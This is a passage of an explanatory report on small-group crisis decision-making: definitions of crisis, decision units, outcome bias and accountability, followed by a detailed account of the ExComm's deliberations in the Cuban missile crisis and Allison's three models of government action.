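# Small-group crisis decision-making from the Cuban missile crisis to pandemic cabinets

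## What counts as a crisis and what makes a decision good

On the evening of Sunday 25 June 1950, President Harry Truman met a small group of advisers to discuss North Korea's invasion of South Korea. They were hopeful at first, but by the end of the week the South Korean army was crumbling. Early on Friday 30 June, Truman committed American ground forces to the war without a vote in Congress. In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, the political scientist Charles Hermann (1969) used those five days as one of his standard examples of a crisis.

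In small-group crisis decision-making, a leader and a few ministers, officials or advisers decide within hours or days what a government will do about an emergency. Researchers study who was in the room, what those people knew, whether anyone argued with them, and who could question them afterwards. Behind this research are two larger questions: whether some ways of arranging such a group lead to better decisions, and what gives so few people the right to decide for millions. Neither can be answered clearly until "crisis" and "better" are defined fairly exactly.

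### Threat, time and surprise

In 1966 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told a Senate subcommittee that the world had gone through 47 international political crises in about five years. Hermann, who cites the figure, complained that most writers on crises never defined the word, and so learned little from one crisis that they could apply to the next. He defined a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, leaves them little time to respond before events alter the choice they face, and takes them by surprise.

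Hermann required all three because he expected people to decide differently when one was missing. In February 1947 Britain told Washington that it would soon stop its financial aid to Greece. The news was alarming and unexpected, but American officials had several weeks to respond and used them to develop new policies that led to the Marshall Plan. The Berlin blockade of June 1948 was urgent and dangerous but hardly a surprise. The Soviet Union had been restricting traffic to the city since January, and General Lucius Clay had proposed an airlift by early April. When the traffic stopped, he called for one to begin the next day. Hermann classed this as a "reflexive" situation, in which leaders mostly carry out plans they have already made.

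When threat, time pressure and surprise coincide, Hermann argued, the matter goes directly to the highest officials, and the few people who handle it can ignore the usual bureaucratic procedures. They have little new information, so they rely on analogies with past events and on their existing views of the adversary. They limit personal quarrels because they feel they must eventually agree. They are also more likely than usual to do far too much or far too little. Hermann illustrated these hypotheses with cases but did not test them in that work. They cover most of the dangers that later researchers looked for.

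Hermann measured all three properties by what the decision-makers perceived. In the missile crisis of 1962, a week passed between John F. Kennedy's first meeting on Tuesday 16 October (misprinted as the 26th in Hermann's text) and the proclamation of the blockade. That was longer than Truman took to decide on Korea, and Hermann reports some evidence that the difference felt even larger to the people involved than it was.

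Later writers dropped surprise from the definition of a crisis. In *The Crisis Approach*, Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers (2017) use a definition that Rosenthal, Charles and 't Hart published in 1989: a serious threat to a system's basic structures or fundamental values, which requires vital decisions "under time pressure and highly uncertain circumstances". By this definition, Berlin in 1948 was a crisis, and so is a pandemic for which a government has had a plan for years. The threat also no longer has to be to the policymakers' own goals. This definition is more useful for comparing wars with bank failures and epidemics, so this report uses it from here on.

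Surprise still seems to affect how people behave, even if it no longer defines a crisis. In *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, Hermann and Dayton (2014) studied 81 cross-border crises and found that policymakers' perceptions of urgency and surprise both helped shape how they made decisions.

Boin and colleagues also distinguish a crisis, in which the worst may still be avoidable, from a disaster, which is an event that people collectively regard as very harmful. Because the worst may not happen, people can dispute whether there is a crisis at all. Some politicians play up a crisis to get action that would otherwise be impossible, and others play one down to keep things as they are. A leader's claim that there is no time to consult more widely may therefore be false, and it also increases the leader's own power.

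### Who decides

A crisis usually involves more than one decision. Researchers often divide it into the separate moments when those in authority have to choose, which the encyclopedia article *Crisis Management* (2014) calls "occasions for decision". Different people may decide at each one.

In *Who Makes Foreign Policy Decisions and How*, Margaret Hermann and Charles Hermann (1989) identify those people by looking for the "ultimate decision unit", meaning whoever can commit or withhold the government's resources on a given matter and whose choice others in the government cannot reverse without serious consequences. They distinguish three forms of this unit.

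- A predominant leader can make the choice alone and stifle opposition. Their illustration is a remark attributed to Abraham Lincoln, who is supposed to have told his cabinet that the vote was eleven to one and that the one had it.
- A single group contains everyone whose agreement is necessary, and its members reach a choice by talking face to face. Cabinets and the Soviet Politburo are examples.
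- Multiple autonomous actors, which later work calls a coalition, are separate people or bodies that can act for the government only together. None of them can compel the others, and no higher body contains them all. An American treaty, which needs both the president and the Senate, is made this way.

A government can move from one form to another as the issue changes, and the boundaries between forms are less sharp than the list suggests. Hermann, Stein and colleagues point out in *Resolve, Accept or Avoid* that when a group sits with a predominant leader throughout the deliberations, the decision may really be collective. Truman's advisers in 1950 could fit either description.

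The form matters because the explanation for a decision depends on it. A predominant leader's decisions depend largely on whether he or she takes in unwelcome information, while a group's depend largely on how quickly its members agree. Hermann and Hermann tested part of this on data from 25 countries between 1959 and 1968. They found that units closed to outside influence took more extreme positions abroad than units open to it, which tended towards caution and compromise.

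Beasley, Kaarbo and colleagues (2001), in *People and Processes in Foreign Policymaking*, then applied a developed version of the scheme to 65 cases from 31 countries. The outcome it predicted matched the historical record in 54 of them. This is encouraging, but the test was weak. The cases were not a representative sample, graduate students prepared about three-quarters of them, mostly from secondary sources, and the people who applied the scheme also reported the historical outcome. The scheme added least where everyone agreed from the start, as the British cabinet did over the invasion of the Falkland Islands.

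The same collection shows how easily outsiders can misjudge who is making the decisions. When Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, officials in Washington believed they were dealing with one predominant leader, Ayatollah Khomeini. Beasley and colleagues conclude that several factions were competing for power and none could settle the matter alone, which would explain why Iran's behaviour kept changing.

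Within a government, too, the body that formally takes a decision can differ from the inner circle, the few people who settle it in practice. Hermann and Hermann count the people who drew up a proposal as the real deciders if a higher body approves it without seriously reviewing it or looking at alternatives. A group can therefore hold the decisive power without any legal standing.

Formal bodies can also make a decision look more widely shared than it was. *Foreign-Policy Advising* (Haney, 2005) describes a commission on Cuba policy that President George W. Bush set up and that reported in 2004. The commission gave the process, in Haney's words, "a veneer of 'inclusion'", but the policy appears to have come from the president and a small group of advisers. Haney also reports the political scientist William Newmann's finding that presidents tend to take advice from fewer and fewer people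 as an administration goes on. Inner circles therefore form outside emergencies too, though an emergency makes them easier to justify.

### A good decision and a good result

Suppose two finance ministers must each choose between the same two plans to rescue a failing bank. The plans cost the same, bring the same benefit if they work and do the same damage if they fail, but plan A has a 90% chance of success and plan B only 30%. The first minister picks A, which fails, and the second picks B, which works. The newspapers will praise the second minister, who made the worse decision but was lucky.

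Decision quality here means how well a group gathered information, compared its options and weighed the risks, regardless of the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who wrote that a decision is "a bet" and that its merit depends on the stakes and the odds. A plan that will probably fail can therefore be better than one that will probably succeed. Suppose plan A has a 90% chance of success and plan B a 30% chance, and success is worth 100 units under either plan. If a failure of A loses 1,000 units and a failure of B loses nothing, A has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10 and B has one of 0.3 × 100 = 30. Any decision that carries a small risk of catastrophe involves a similar trade-off.

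Baron and Hershey allow that an outcome can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew when the observer has no better source. Under the original plans, with equal stakes, an outsider who has no idea which one a minister chose might think each equally likely. If the rescue fails, the probability that the minister chose A drops from 50% to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. If it succeeds, the probability rises to 75%. Once the outsider can read the papers and see that the minister chose A on sound estimates, the result is no further evidence of whether that choice was good. This is one practical reason to keep good records, since without them people have little except the outcome to judge by.

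People judge decisions by their outcomes even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey told 20 students the odds in a set of medical decisions and asked them to rate each decision from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. The sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found a larger effect, of roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

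Real crises are harder to judge than these exercises because the participants have no agreed probabilities to work from, and the quality of their decision depends partly on how carefully they estimate them. The historical record is probably lopsided as well. As Baron and Hershey remark, governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well, so investigators are likely to know more about the faults of groups that failed than about the same faults in groups that succeeded. Researchers have tried to test whether a better process leads to better outcomes by scoring past crises on both.

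### The right to decide and the duty to explain

People can make a decision carefully without having legitimacy, which is the right to decide for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this normative sense from the sociologist Max Weber's descriptive sense, in which a regime is legitimate when people believe that it is. Public trust in a leader during an emergency is evidence of legitimacy only in Weber's sense.

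Accountability concerns what happens after a decision. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament or a court, that can question them, pass judgement and bring consequences. Publishing the minutes is not enough to meet this definition, because nobody has to read them and respond.

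In parliamentary systems such as the United Kingdom's, cabinet ministers also work under collective responsibility. The prime minister and the cabinet stay in office only while the elected chamber supports them, and they answer to it together. Ministers may oppose a policy in private, but once the cabinet has settled it, they are expected to defend it in public or resign. The rule covers ministers who were not at the meeting, so when five ministers direct a war on behalf of a cabinet of twenty, the other fifteen have to defend choices they did not make and may have heard about only later. In the United States, by contrast, cabinet members advise and the president decides, as Truman did in 1950.

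### The cases

The groups below ranged from a handful of people to a full cabinet. Their sizes are approximate because attendance varied between meetings. The period before the Iraq war contrasts usefully with the other cases because Tony Blair's government had about a year to consult more widely.

| Case and date | Body | Approximate size | Time available | Who had little or no part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
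| British war cabinets, 1916, 1940 and 1982 | Small ministerial body acting for the full cabinet | About 5 ministers at the start | Weeks to years of war, with hours or days for single choices | Most other cabinet ministers |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | ExComm (Executive Committee of the National Security Council), Kennedy's advisory group | About 15 | Six days from the first meeting to the public announcement | Congress, allied governments and most of the cabinet |
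| Approach to the Iraq war, 2002–03 | Informal meetings around Tony Blair | A handful | About a year | Most cabinet ministers |
| Bank rescues, September–October 2008 | Finance ministers, central bankers and senior officials in the US and UK | A few principals in each country, with staff | A night or a weekend, before markets opened | Legislatures, at the moment of choice |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, March 2011 | Prime Minister Naoto Kan and those around him in his office | About 10 | Hours | Much of the government's emergency staff, and local mayors |
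| COVID-19 in the UK, from March 2020 | The governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast | From a handful to a full cabinet | Days | Legislatures, before the first lockdown; in London, often most ministers |
| COVID-19 in Germany, 2020–21 | Conference of the chancellor and the heads of the 16 states | 17 leaders, with aides | Days, with some single sittings running late into the night | Federal and state parliaments |

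## Who sat on the ExComm and how it chose the blockade

On the morning of Tuesday 16 October 1962, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, showed President John F. Kennedy photographs that a U-2 spy plane had taken over Cuba two days before. Intelligence analysts had found Soviet missile sites in them. Kennedy listed the officials he wanted to consult, told Bundy to assemble them later that morning and sent for his brother Robert, the attorney general. Fifteen men came, according to the historian Sheldon Stern in the History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 1)*.

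Kennedy formally created the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, on 22 October, when he signed *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (1962). He had already settled on a blockade, which he announced on television that evening. Historians also use the name ExComm for the group during the previous six days, when it had no formal standing but did its best-known work.

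### Members, guests and absentees

Kennedy's order made him chairman and named twelve other regular members by office. They were to meet every morning at ten in the Cabinet Room.

| Office | Holder in October 1962 |
|---|---|
| President (chairman) | John F. Kennedy |
| Vice president | Lyndon Johnson |
| Secretary of state | Dean Rusk |
| Secretary of defense | Robert McNamara |
| Secretary of the treasury | Douglas Dillon |
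| Attorney general | Robert Kennedy |
| Director of central intelligence | John McCone |
| Under secretary of state | George Ball |
| Deputy secretary of defense | Roswell Gilpatric |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | General Maxwell Taylor |
| Ambassador-at-large | Llewellyn Thompson |
| Special counsel to the president | Theodore Sorensen |
| Special assistant for national security affairs | McGeorge Bundy |

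Others came when Kennedy or a department wanted them. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department and Edwin Martin and U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department attended often. Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, and Charles Bohlen, who was about to leave for Paris as ambassador, advised on the Soviet Union. Kennedy also invited Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state. For the meeting of 26 October, the Miller Center's *Executive Committee Meeting of the National Security Council* also lists Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations; John McCloy, a banker and former diplomat; and Donald Wilson of the U.S. Information Agency.

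Kennedy had reason to be careful about how he took advice after April 1961, when he approved the Bay of Pigs landing, in which CIA-trained Cuban exiles failed disastrously to overthrow Fidel Castro. As Steyer and Laroche (2013) explain in their *Book review* of a study of the ExComm by the sociologist David Gibson, the group was meant to avoid three faults of the Bay of Pigs decision: trusting experts uncritically, falling in with the president's opinion and letting domestic politics cloud its judgement. Kennedy was free to ignore the group's advice.

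Most of the cabinet took no part in the ExComm's discussions. On Thursday 18 October, with the crisis still secret, Kennedy kept to his published schedule and attended a cabinet meeting on the budget. The missile group met half an hour after it ended. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow 2001) lists the identifiable speakers on the tapes of the two meetings, and only Kennedy, Dillon and Sorensen appear on both lists. Congressional leaders and allied governments learned of the missiles only when Kennedy was about to act. The heads of the army, navy and air force were also outside the group, and Taylor spoke for them.

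### From air strike to blockade

The group first discussed an air strike. On 16 October General Marshall Carter, McCone's deputy, thought the missiles could be ready to fire within two weeks, according to the University of Virginia Press's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. By the end of that first meeting, Kennedy was saying that the United States would certainly take out the missiles, but he left open whether to bomb other targets too, or to invade.

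In an interview long afterwards for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric recalled that he and McNamara had looked for "something less than the air strike plan" over lunch. They weighed the two sides against each other on the back of an envelope and came up with a naval blockade that would avoid firing on Soviet ships if possible.

Kennedy spent Wednesday 17 October campaigning in Connecticut, and about fifteen officials met for several hours without him. Naftali and Zelikow describe this as the first time the officials discussed a blockade in detail. Almost all leaned towards a political approach before any bombing, but McNamara and Taylor worried that diplomacy would give the Soviets warning. McNamara and Gilpatric thought the missiles made little difference to the overall nuclear balance, while McCone and Taylor thought they changed it. Acheson wanted an immediate strike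 without negotiation.

Kennedy flew back that evening, and his brother and Sorensen left the others at dinner to meet his plane. Sorensen gave him a written summary with about twenty unresolved questions, and Kennedy decided to stay out of the talks until the next day. His absence that afternoon had owed more to secrecy and the coming elections than to any theory of group discussion, but staying away from the evening session was a choice. When the others resumed at ten o'clock, Rusk came out for a strike without prior negotiation, and Taylor and McCone supported him. Bohlen wanted to give the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, an ultimatum first. Thompson, Martin and Gilpatric preferred a complete blockade together with a declaration of war. Towards midnight Robert Kennedy summed up five options:

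- an ultimatum to Khrushchev, followed by a strike
- a limited strike without warning, though with notice to key allies
- a political warning, then a naval blockade and readiness for further action
- a large strike after some political preparation
- an immediate invasion

Overnight several members wrote short papers for the president. Dillon opposed any negotiation and recommended a blockade and a demand that Cuba start removing the weapons, with an air strike if it refused. Ball argued that a surprise attack would recall Pearl Harbor and "condemn us as hypocrites in the opinion of the world". He wanted a blockade that might eventually bring down Castro's government. Bohlen's case for an ultimatum apparently persuaded Rusk, who had argued the opposite a few hours earlier and now decided to show the paper to the others. Stevenson, who was outside the group, had already written to urge Kennedy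 to send envoys to Khrushchev and Castro before using force.

Meanwhile the Joint Chiefs were planning air strikes of five sizes. The smallest, against missile and nuclear storage sites alone, needed 52 sorties (single flights by one aircraft). The largest, a prelude to invasion, needed 2,002. The president wanted a small strike, but the chiefs opposed any strike limited to the missile sites. Their estimates kept growing as the staff found new targets and added escorts, until Taylor complained to them about "defeating yourselves with your own cleverness".

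On the morning of 18 October analysts reported that they had found sites for a second type of missile with twice the range of the first, enough to reach almost all of the continental United States except the Pacific Northwest. McNamara told McCone that he now favoured prompt and decisive action, and Taylor came to support a full invasion. At the meeting that followed, McCone passed on an estimate that between 16 and 32 missiles would be operational within about a week. Kennedy asked which course would most reduce the chance of a nuclear exchange, "which obviously is the final failure".

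The next morning Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs separately before leaving on another campaign trip. By then analysts considered two of the missile sites operational. General Curtis LeMay of the air force told Kennedy that a blockade would lead to war and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich", according to the transcript in *Meeting with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on the Cuban Missile Crisis*. While Kennedy was away, his advisers divided into groups at the State Department. One group wrote the case for a blockade and another the case for a strike. They then criticised each other's papers and revised their own.

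Kennedy came back early, pleading a cold, and heard both cases on Saturday 20 October. According to the minutes, which the website JFK: The Last Speech (2026) reproduces as *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting*, McNamara listed the disadvantages of a blockade first. It would take a long time to get rid of the missiles, cause serious political trouble at home and perhaps make the United States look weaker abroad. He then said that a blockade would upset the allies least, avoid a surprise attack "contrary to our tradition", fit the country's claim to lead the free world, and avoid a sudden blow that might provoke the Soviet Union into escalating towards general war. Kennedy pointed out that more missiles would become operational in the meantime, but he chose the blockade and continued preparing for an air strike.

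### Two letters and a secret offer

The administration called the blockade a "quarantine" and limited it to military cargo. It took effect on 24 October. Work on the missile sites continued, and the advisers turned to deciding which ships to stop. *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987) credits the United Nations secretary-general, U Thant, with giving Khrushchev a way to keep his ships back without appearing to obey an American order.

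On Friday 26 October a long private letter arrived from Khrushchev, in which he vaguely suggested that the Soviet military presence would become unnecessary if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. In a second, public letter on Saturday, he added the condition that the United States remove the fifteen Jupiter missiles it had placed in Turkey under NATO. The same day a surface-to-air missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba, killing its pilot, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace.

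Most of the advisers wanted to answer the first letter and ignore the second. They feared that trading away the Jupiters under threat would look like abandoning Turkey. Kennedy kept returning to the trade because he thought much of the world would consider it fair, and he doubted that Khrushchev could drop a demand he had just made in public. After hours of discussion, he let his advisers draft a letter accepting the terms of Friday's message without mentioning Turkey specifically.

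Between the afternoon and evening sessions, a smaller group moved to the Oval Office to discuss what Robert Kennedy should tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Bundy later recalled that the group was the president, Robert Kennedy, Rusk, McNamara, Ball, Gilpatric, Thompson, Sorensen and himself. They agreed that Robert Kennedy would privately assure Dobrynin that the Jupiters would leave Turkey soon, on condition that the Soviets never presented this as a bargain. They also agreed to tell no one else about the assurance. Robert Kennedy met Dobrynin at 7:45 that evening.

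Vice President Johnson, Dillon, McCone, who headed the CIA, and Taylor, the president's chief military adviser, were not told of the secret offer on Turkey. Neither were Nitze, Stevenson and most of the others who attended from time to time. When the full group met again at nine that evening, it discussed calling up reserves and preparing for an invasion, and some of those present did not know that the United States had just made the offer. Khrushchev's acceptance reached Washington at nine the next morning.

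Kennedy had created the ExComm to help him run the executive branch through the crisis, yet he settled the crisis's most delicate question with only the eight advisers he chose to tell. Secrecy made the concession easier to offer, since a public trade would have angered Turkey and perhaps Congress. It also gave the people most likely to object no chance to do so.

### What the tapes cover

So much is known about these arguments because Kennedy secretly recorded many of them. He had a taping system installed in July 1962 and turned it on with a hidden switch. His advisers, except possibly his brother, did not know about it. The government declassified the more than twenty hours of missile crisis recordings in the 1990s.

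Zelikow and May (2001), in *The Presidential Recordings Project*, argue that such tapes capture advisers adapting to each other's arguments and changing their minds, which memoirs lose because people rarely remember such shifts accurately. But transcribing the tapes takes judgement. Someone who expects a word in a blurred passage tends to hear it, so at least four people listened to every Kennedy meeting in Zelikow and May's edition. They also had to decide whether the slip mattered when a speaker said "sixteen" and then "sixty". Stern, who has made his own transcriptions, considers anyone who transcribes such a tape partly the author of a new source.

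The gaps in Kennedy's recordings matter more than the unclear words, because the tapes omit the meetings where the blockade was chosen and the Jupiter offer was agreed. The blockade meeting, on 20 October, took place in the White House family quarters and survives only in minutes. The Jupiter discussion, in the Oval Office on 27 October, survives only in recollections. Kennedy recorded in the White House, so there is also no tape of the State Department sessions of 17 and 19 October, when his advisers did much of their arguing without him.

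### How a frightening ending dropped out of the talk

Gibson studied the recordings to learn how the group managed to choose the blockade when every option looked bad. He used conversation analysis, the close study of how people take turns speaking. Usually one person speaks at a time, others come in where that turn might end, and what they say must connect with something just said. For *Talk at the Brink* (2012), he selected about five hours of talk on three decisions and made new transcripts.

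Much of this talk consisted of stories about the future, in which the United States did one thing, the Soviets did another, and so on. Because these events had not happened, nobody could settle an argument about them by saying what they had seen. Steyer and Laroche explain that such a story was convincing only if each step led plausibly to the next, and that adding or removing a single step could change the ending.

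In an exchange from the first meeting, which Stern describes for the History News Network, three speakers quickly built a story in which waiting and then bombing led to nuclear explosions in American cities. Taylor said that nobody could know exactly when the missiles would be ready and that air strikes would not destroy "a hundred percent" of them. Rusk added that if the Russians fired any missiles that survived, "we're in a general nuclear war". McNamara returned to the question of timing. If the missiles became operational before the strike, he said, he did not believe that "we can knock them out before they can be launched", and a launch would almost certainly bring chaos to part of the East Coast.

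A blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba. If Khrushchev refused to withdraw them, Kennedy might end up bombing them a few days later, when more were ready to fire. At first, the advisers repeatedly said that a blockade could end this way. In *Telling, but Perhaps not Believing* (2012), Gibson reports that from 18 October they began to leave this outcome out, though they went over the blockade again and again as if for the first time. When Robert Kennedy or Bundy tried to bring it up, others interrupted them, talked over them or carried on as if nobody had heard. Once the next speaker had taken up a different point, the warning no longer followed from anything just said, and whoever wanted to raise it had to start again.

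Gibson's *Avoiding catastrophe* (2011) calls this "suppression" and includes milder forms, such as leaving a danger out, describing it vaguely or censoring oneself. No one has to plan it. Gibson even thinks it helped, because a group that insisted on following every scenario to its worst outcome might have been unable to choose.

He finds related habits in the other two decisions. When ships approached the quarantine line, the group kept finding reasons not to stop particular vessels and hardly discussed the consequences of letting them through. Because the ships kept moving, delaying the decision meant letting them pass. On 27 October, Kennedy and his advisers each repeated their own prediction of how Khrushchev would react and seldom addressed the other side's directly. Kennedy ended up giving different answers in public and in private.

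Gibson shows convincingly that the recorded talk became selective, but it is less certain that this changed Kennedy's mind. Much of the movement towards a blockade happened in sessions that nobody taped, and according to the minutes of 20 October, Kennedy himself raised the objection that more missiles would become operational. By then two sites were already thought to be ready, so an immediate air strike carried some of the same danger and the objection no longer counted only against the blockade. Gibson also notes that Kennedy worried aloud about the risks after announcing the blockade, so he evidently had not forgotten them even though his advisers had stopped mentioning them.

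### Robert Kennedy's version

For decades most readers learned about these meetings from Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969, the year after his assassination. He presents himself as an early supporter of the blockade in a group that debated as equals and worried deeply about the morality of a surprise attack. Stern, who was the historian at the John F. Kennedy Library and the first person outside the ExComm to hear the tapes, calls the book "a largely fictional account" in the History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*.

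His strongest example comes from the first day, 16 October. Arthur Schlesinger, Robert Kennedy's biographer, found in Robert Kennedy's papers a remark from that day that bombing the missile sites and airports would "kill an awful lot of people", and took it as proof that he had opposed force from the start. On the tape, Robert Kennedy is arguing that bombing would be too weak a response and that the United States should invade, minutes after General Taylor had warned about getting stuck in the "deep mud of Cuba".

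Stern checks the memoir's other claims in the same way. It says Rusk often missed meetings, but he attended 19 of the 20 that President Kennedy recorded and was the only participant who openly challenged Robert Kennedy's aggressive proposals. It also says the president had ordered the Jupiters out of Turkey before the crisis, when he had only discussed removing them. The memoir credits Robert Kennedy and Sorensen with the idea of accepting Khrushchev's first letter and ignoring the second, later known as the "Trollope ploy" after the novelist whose heroines treat a vague gesture as a marriage proposal. Stern calls this a myth that hid the missile trade. The public reply did follow the first letter, but the president also answered the second with a private assurance. Welch and Blight had repeated the usual version in 1987, although they also mentioned that assurance.

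Stern is more convincing wherever the tapes cover the event, but he goes too far when he treats them as a complete record. He rejects the claim that McNamara became a leading advocate of the blockade, yet the minutes of 20 October show McNamara presenting the case for it, and Gilpatric remembered him as its strong supporter. Stern also calls it "completely untrue" that the moral question took up more time in the first five days than any other. He may well be right, but advisers spent much of those five days in rooms without a microphone, and Ball's paper of 17 October makes the same moral argument. The memoir is unreliable, especially about its author, but it is not wrong on every point.

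### A careful debate or an audience

Some see the ExComm as a model of how a small group should deliberate, a view the psychologist Irving Janis made famous. The advisers had several days before they had to act. They kept several options open, brought in people with experience of Moscow, put their arguments in writing and criticised each other's papers. Rusk, McNamara and Taylor each changed position within about a day on 17 and 18 October, which would be odd if they had only been speaking for their departments.

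The debate was less thorough than that description implies. According to Steyer and Laroche, Gibson found no systematic comparison of all the options, and Paul Anderson, working in 1983 from notes of four meetings, had already found that the group mostly considered a series of yes-or-no choices. Stern also notes that when Kennedy and his advisers wondered on the first day why Khrushchev had sent the missiles, nobody suggested he might want to protect Cuba from the United States. Yet the administration was running a covert campaign of sabotage there and plotting to kill Castro, and at least some of the men in the room knew about it.

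The opposite view is that the advisers were mainly an audience for a president who knew what he wanted. Kennedy chose them, chaired their meetings and could overrule them. At the first formal session, on 23 October, he and his brother seem to have arranged beforehand for Robert Kennedy to ask McCone an awkward question about when the missiles were discovered, so that the others would hear a helpful answer. The University of Virginia Press transcript's editors infer this from a brief exchange on the tape. The Jupiter offer is stronger evidence for this view. Kennedy had favoured a trade all day against nearly everyone's advice, and he got one by taking some of the group into another room.

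That view fits the second week much better than the first. On 16 October Kennedy expected to bomb the missile sites, and four days later he chose not to. In between, his advisers had worked out an alternative, argued over it and written it down, and the estimates for a strike had grown. Nobody can show how much the advisers changed his mind, since the decisive conversations went unrecorded and he might have drawn back from bombing anyway. But he clearly had not decided on a blockade before their discussions began. By 27 October he had firmer views, and the advisers influenced the wording of his public reply more than the terms that ended the crisis.

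## Three explanations of what governments do in a crisis

The record of the ExComm's arguments does not settle why the United States chose a blockade. It may have been the best option, the air force may have made the main alternative look worse than it was, or the men who favoured a blockade may have been the ones Kennedy trusted most. The political scientist Graham Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, worked out all three explanations and argued that each rested on different assumptions about what a government is. His book on the subject, *Essence of Decision*, followed in 1971 and became a standard university text.

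Allison compared foreign policy to a game of chess on a screen that shows the moves but not who is making them. A viewer would at first assume that one person was moving the pieces according to a plan. After several games, the viewer might suspect that a loose alliance of organisations was moving them, each by its own routine, or that several players with different aims were bargaining over every move. Allison thought most writers on foreign policy assumed a single player without realising it.

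| | Rational actor (Model I) | Organisational process (Model II) | Bureaucratic politics (Model III) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A nation's choice | The output of large organisations | The result of bargaining among officials |
| What it takes as given | The government behaves like one person with consistent goals and a single estimate of what each option would bring | The government is a set of loosely allied organisations with their own priorities and rehearsed procedures | Officials share power, see different sides of a problem and want different things |
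| What it predicts | An option becomes less likely as its costs rise or its chance of success falls | An organisation will do tomorrow roughly what it does today | Officials' views tend to follow from their posts, and the outcome may be one that nobody intended |

### Why a blockade?

An analyst using the rational actor model would say that the blockade was the best answer to a strategic problem. Doing nothing would have left the Soviet Union with far more missiles able to reach the United States. Diplomacy would have given the Soviets time to finish the missile sites. A secret approach to Castro would have been pointless because Soviet troops controlled the missiles, and an invasion would have set American soldiers against about 20,000 of those troops. An air strike would have killed Russians and invited retaliation against Berlin or Turkey. The blockade was firm without being immediately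 violent, and it left Khrushchev to decide whether to risk a clash. Any fighting would have begun at sea in the Caribbean, where the United States was strongest. Allison wrote this as a typical analyst's account and did not endorse it.

The organisational process model focuses on what the armed forces were able to offer. Allison's starkest example comes from 1914, when Tsar Nicholas II could order the Russian army to mobilise fully or not at all, because it had no procedure for mobilising in part. In 1962 Kennedy and most of his advisers at first wanted a "surgical" strike on the missile sites alone. According to Allison, air force planners started instead from an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, with targets that included airfields, storage depots and the artillery facing the American naval base at Guantánamo. Because their manuals classed the missiles as "mobile", the planners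 assumed that they would have to bomb widely. On Sunday 21 October, the day after he chose the blockade, Kennedy asked about a small strike again, and the head of the air force's tactical forces would guarantee no better than 90% effectiveness. Allison writes that nobody established until the second week that moving a missile and putting it back together took six days.

Allison's bureaucratic politics explanation begins with Kennedy's position. Republicans had made Cuba their main issue in the coming congressional elections. In September Kennedy had publicly denied that there were offensive missiles on the island and promised to act if any appeared. Bundy repeated the denial on 14 October, as a U-2 was photographing the missiles. This made it very hard for Kennedy to do nothing, and the choice between a strike and a blockade came to depend on who supported each. McNamara, Robert Kennedy and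 Sorensen, all close to the president, united behind the blockade. The strike's supporters included the Joint Chiefs, McCone and Acheson, and Allison thought their support gave Kennedy reason to hesitate. Allison considered the outcome a lucky coincidence, and thought Kennedy might have chosen the strike if any one of several circumstances had been different.

The three accounts differ most clearly on what would have led Kennedy to bomb the sites. In the rational actor account, a strike needed to offer a better balance of risk and gain. In the organisational account, the air force needed to present a small strike plan it believed in. In the political account, it might have been enough for McNamara to argue for a strike. These conditions overlap, so the choice of the blockade alone cannot show which explanation is right. A discouraging estimate from the air force would also put off a rational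 president, and Allison uses that same estimate in both his organisational and his political explanations.

### What Allison got wrong

Allison wrote before the tapes were available and relied on the public record and interviews with participants, so he repeated some of their mistakes. He writes that Robert Kennedy looked "from the outset" for an alternative to the air strike, but on the tape of the first day Kennedy argues for an invasion. Allison also writes that McNamara held firmly to the blockade, but McNamara wavered on 18 October. The coalition that supposedly secured the blockade was looser and formed later than Allison believed.

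Allison was also wrong that nobody carefully examined a small air strike in the first week. The Joint Chiefs had planned one by 18 October and disliked it. Their doubts did not depend entirely on a word in a manual, since Taylor had warned from the start that bombing might miss some missiles. Allison was partly right, because the planners did keep adding targets. But the air force did not withhold the small strike from the president, who had sound reasons to reject it.

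Another error concerned the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. Allison's article and Robert Kennedy's memoir both say that the president had ordered them out before the crisis. Welch and Blight print a letter in which Rusk remembers it differently. Rusk raised the matter with the Turkish foreign minister, Selim Sarper, in May 1961. Sarper replied that his government had just persuaded parliament to pay for the missiles and would be embarrassed to give them up. He also wanted to wait until American submarines carrying Polaris missiles could replace them, in the spring of 1963 at the earliest. Kennedy accepted some delay. Rusk had his own department's reputation to protect, but the transcript of 27 October supports him, because nobody mentions an earlier order and Kennedy shows no anger about one.

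### Where officials sat and where they stood

The best-known line in Allison's article is "where you stand depends on where you sit", which he credits to Don K. Price. It means that an official's job predicts his opinion. The ExComm is a good test of this because so many of its members' opinions are on record.

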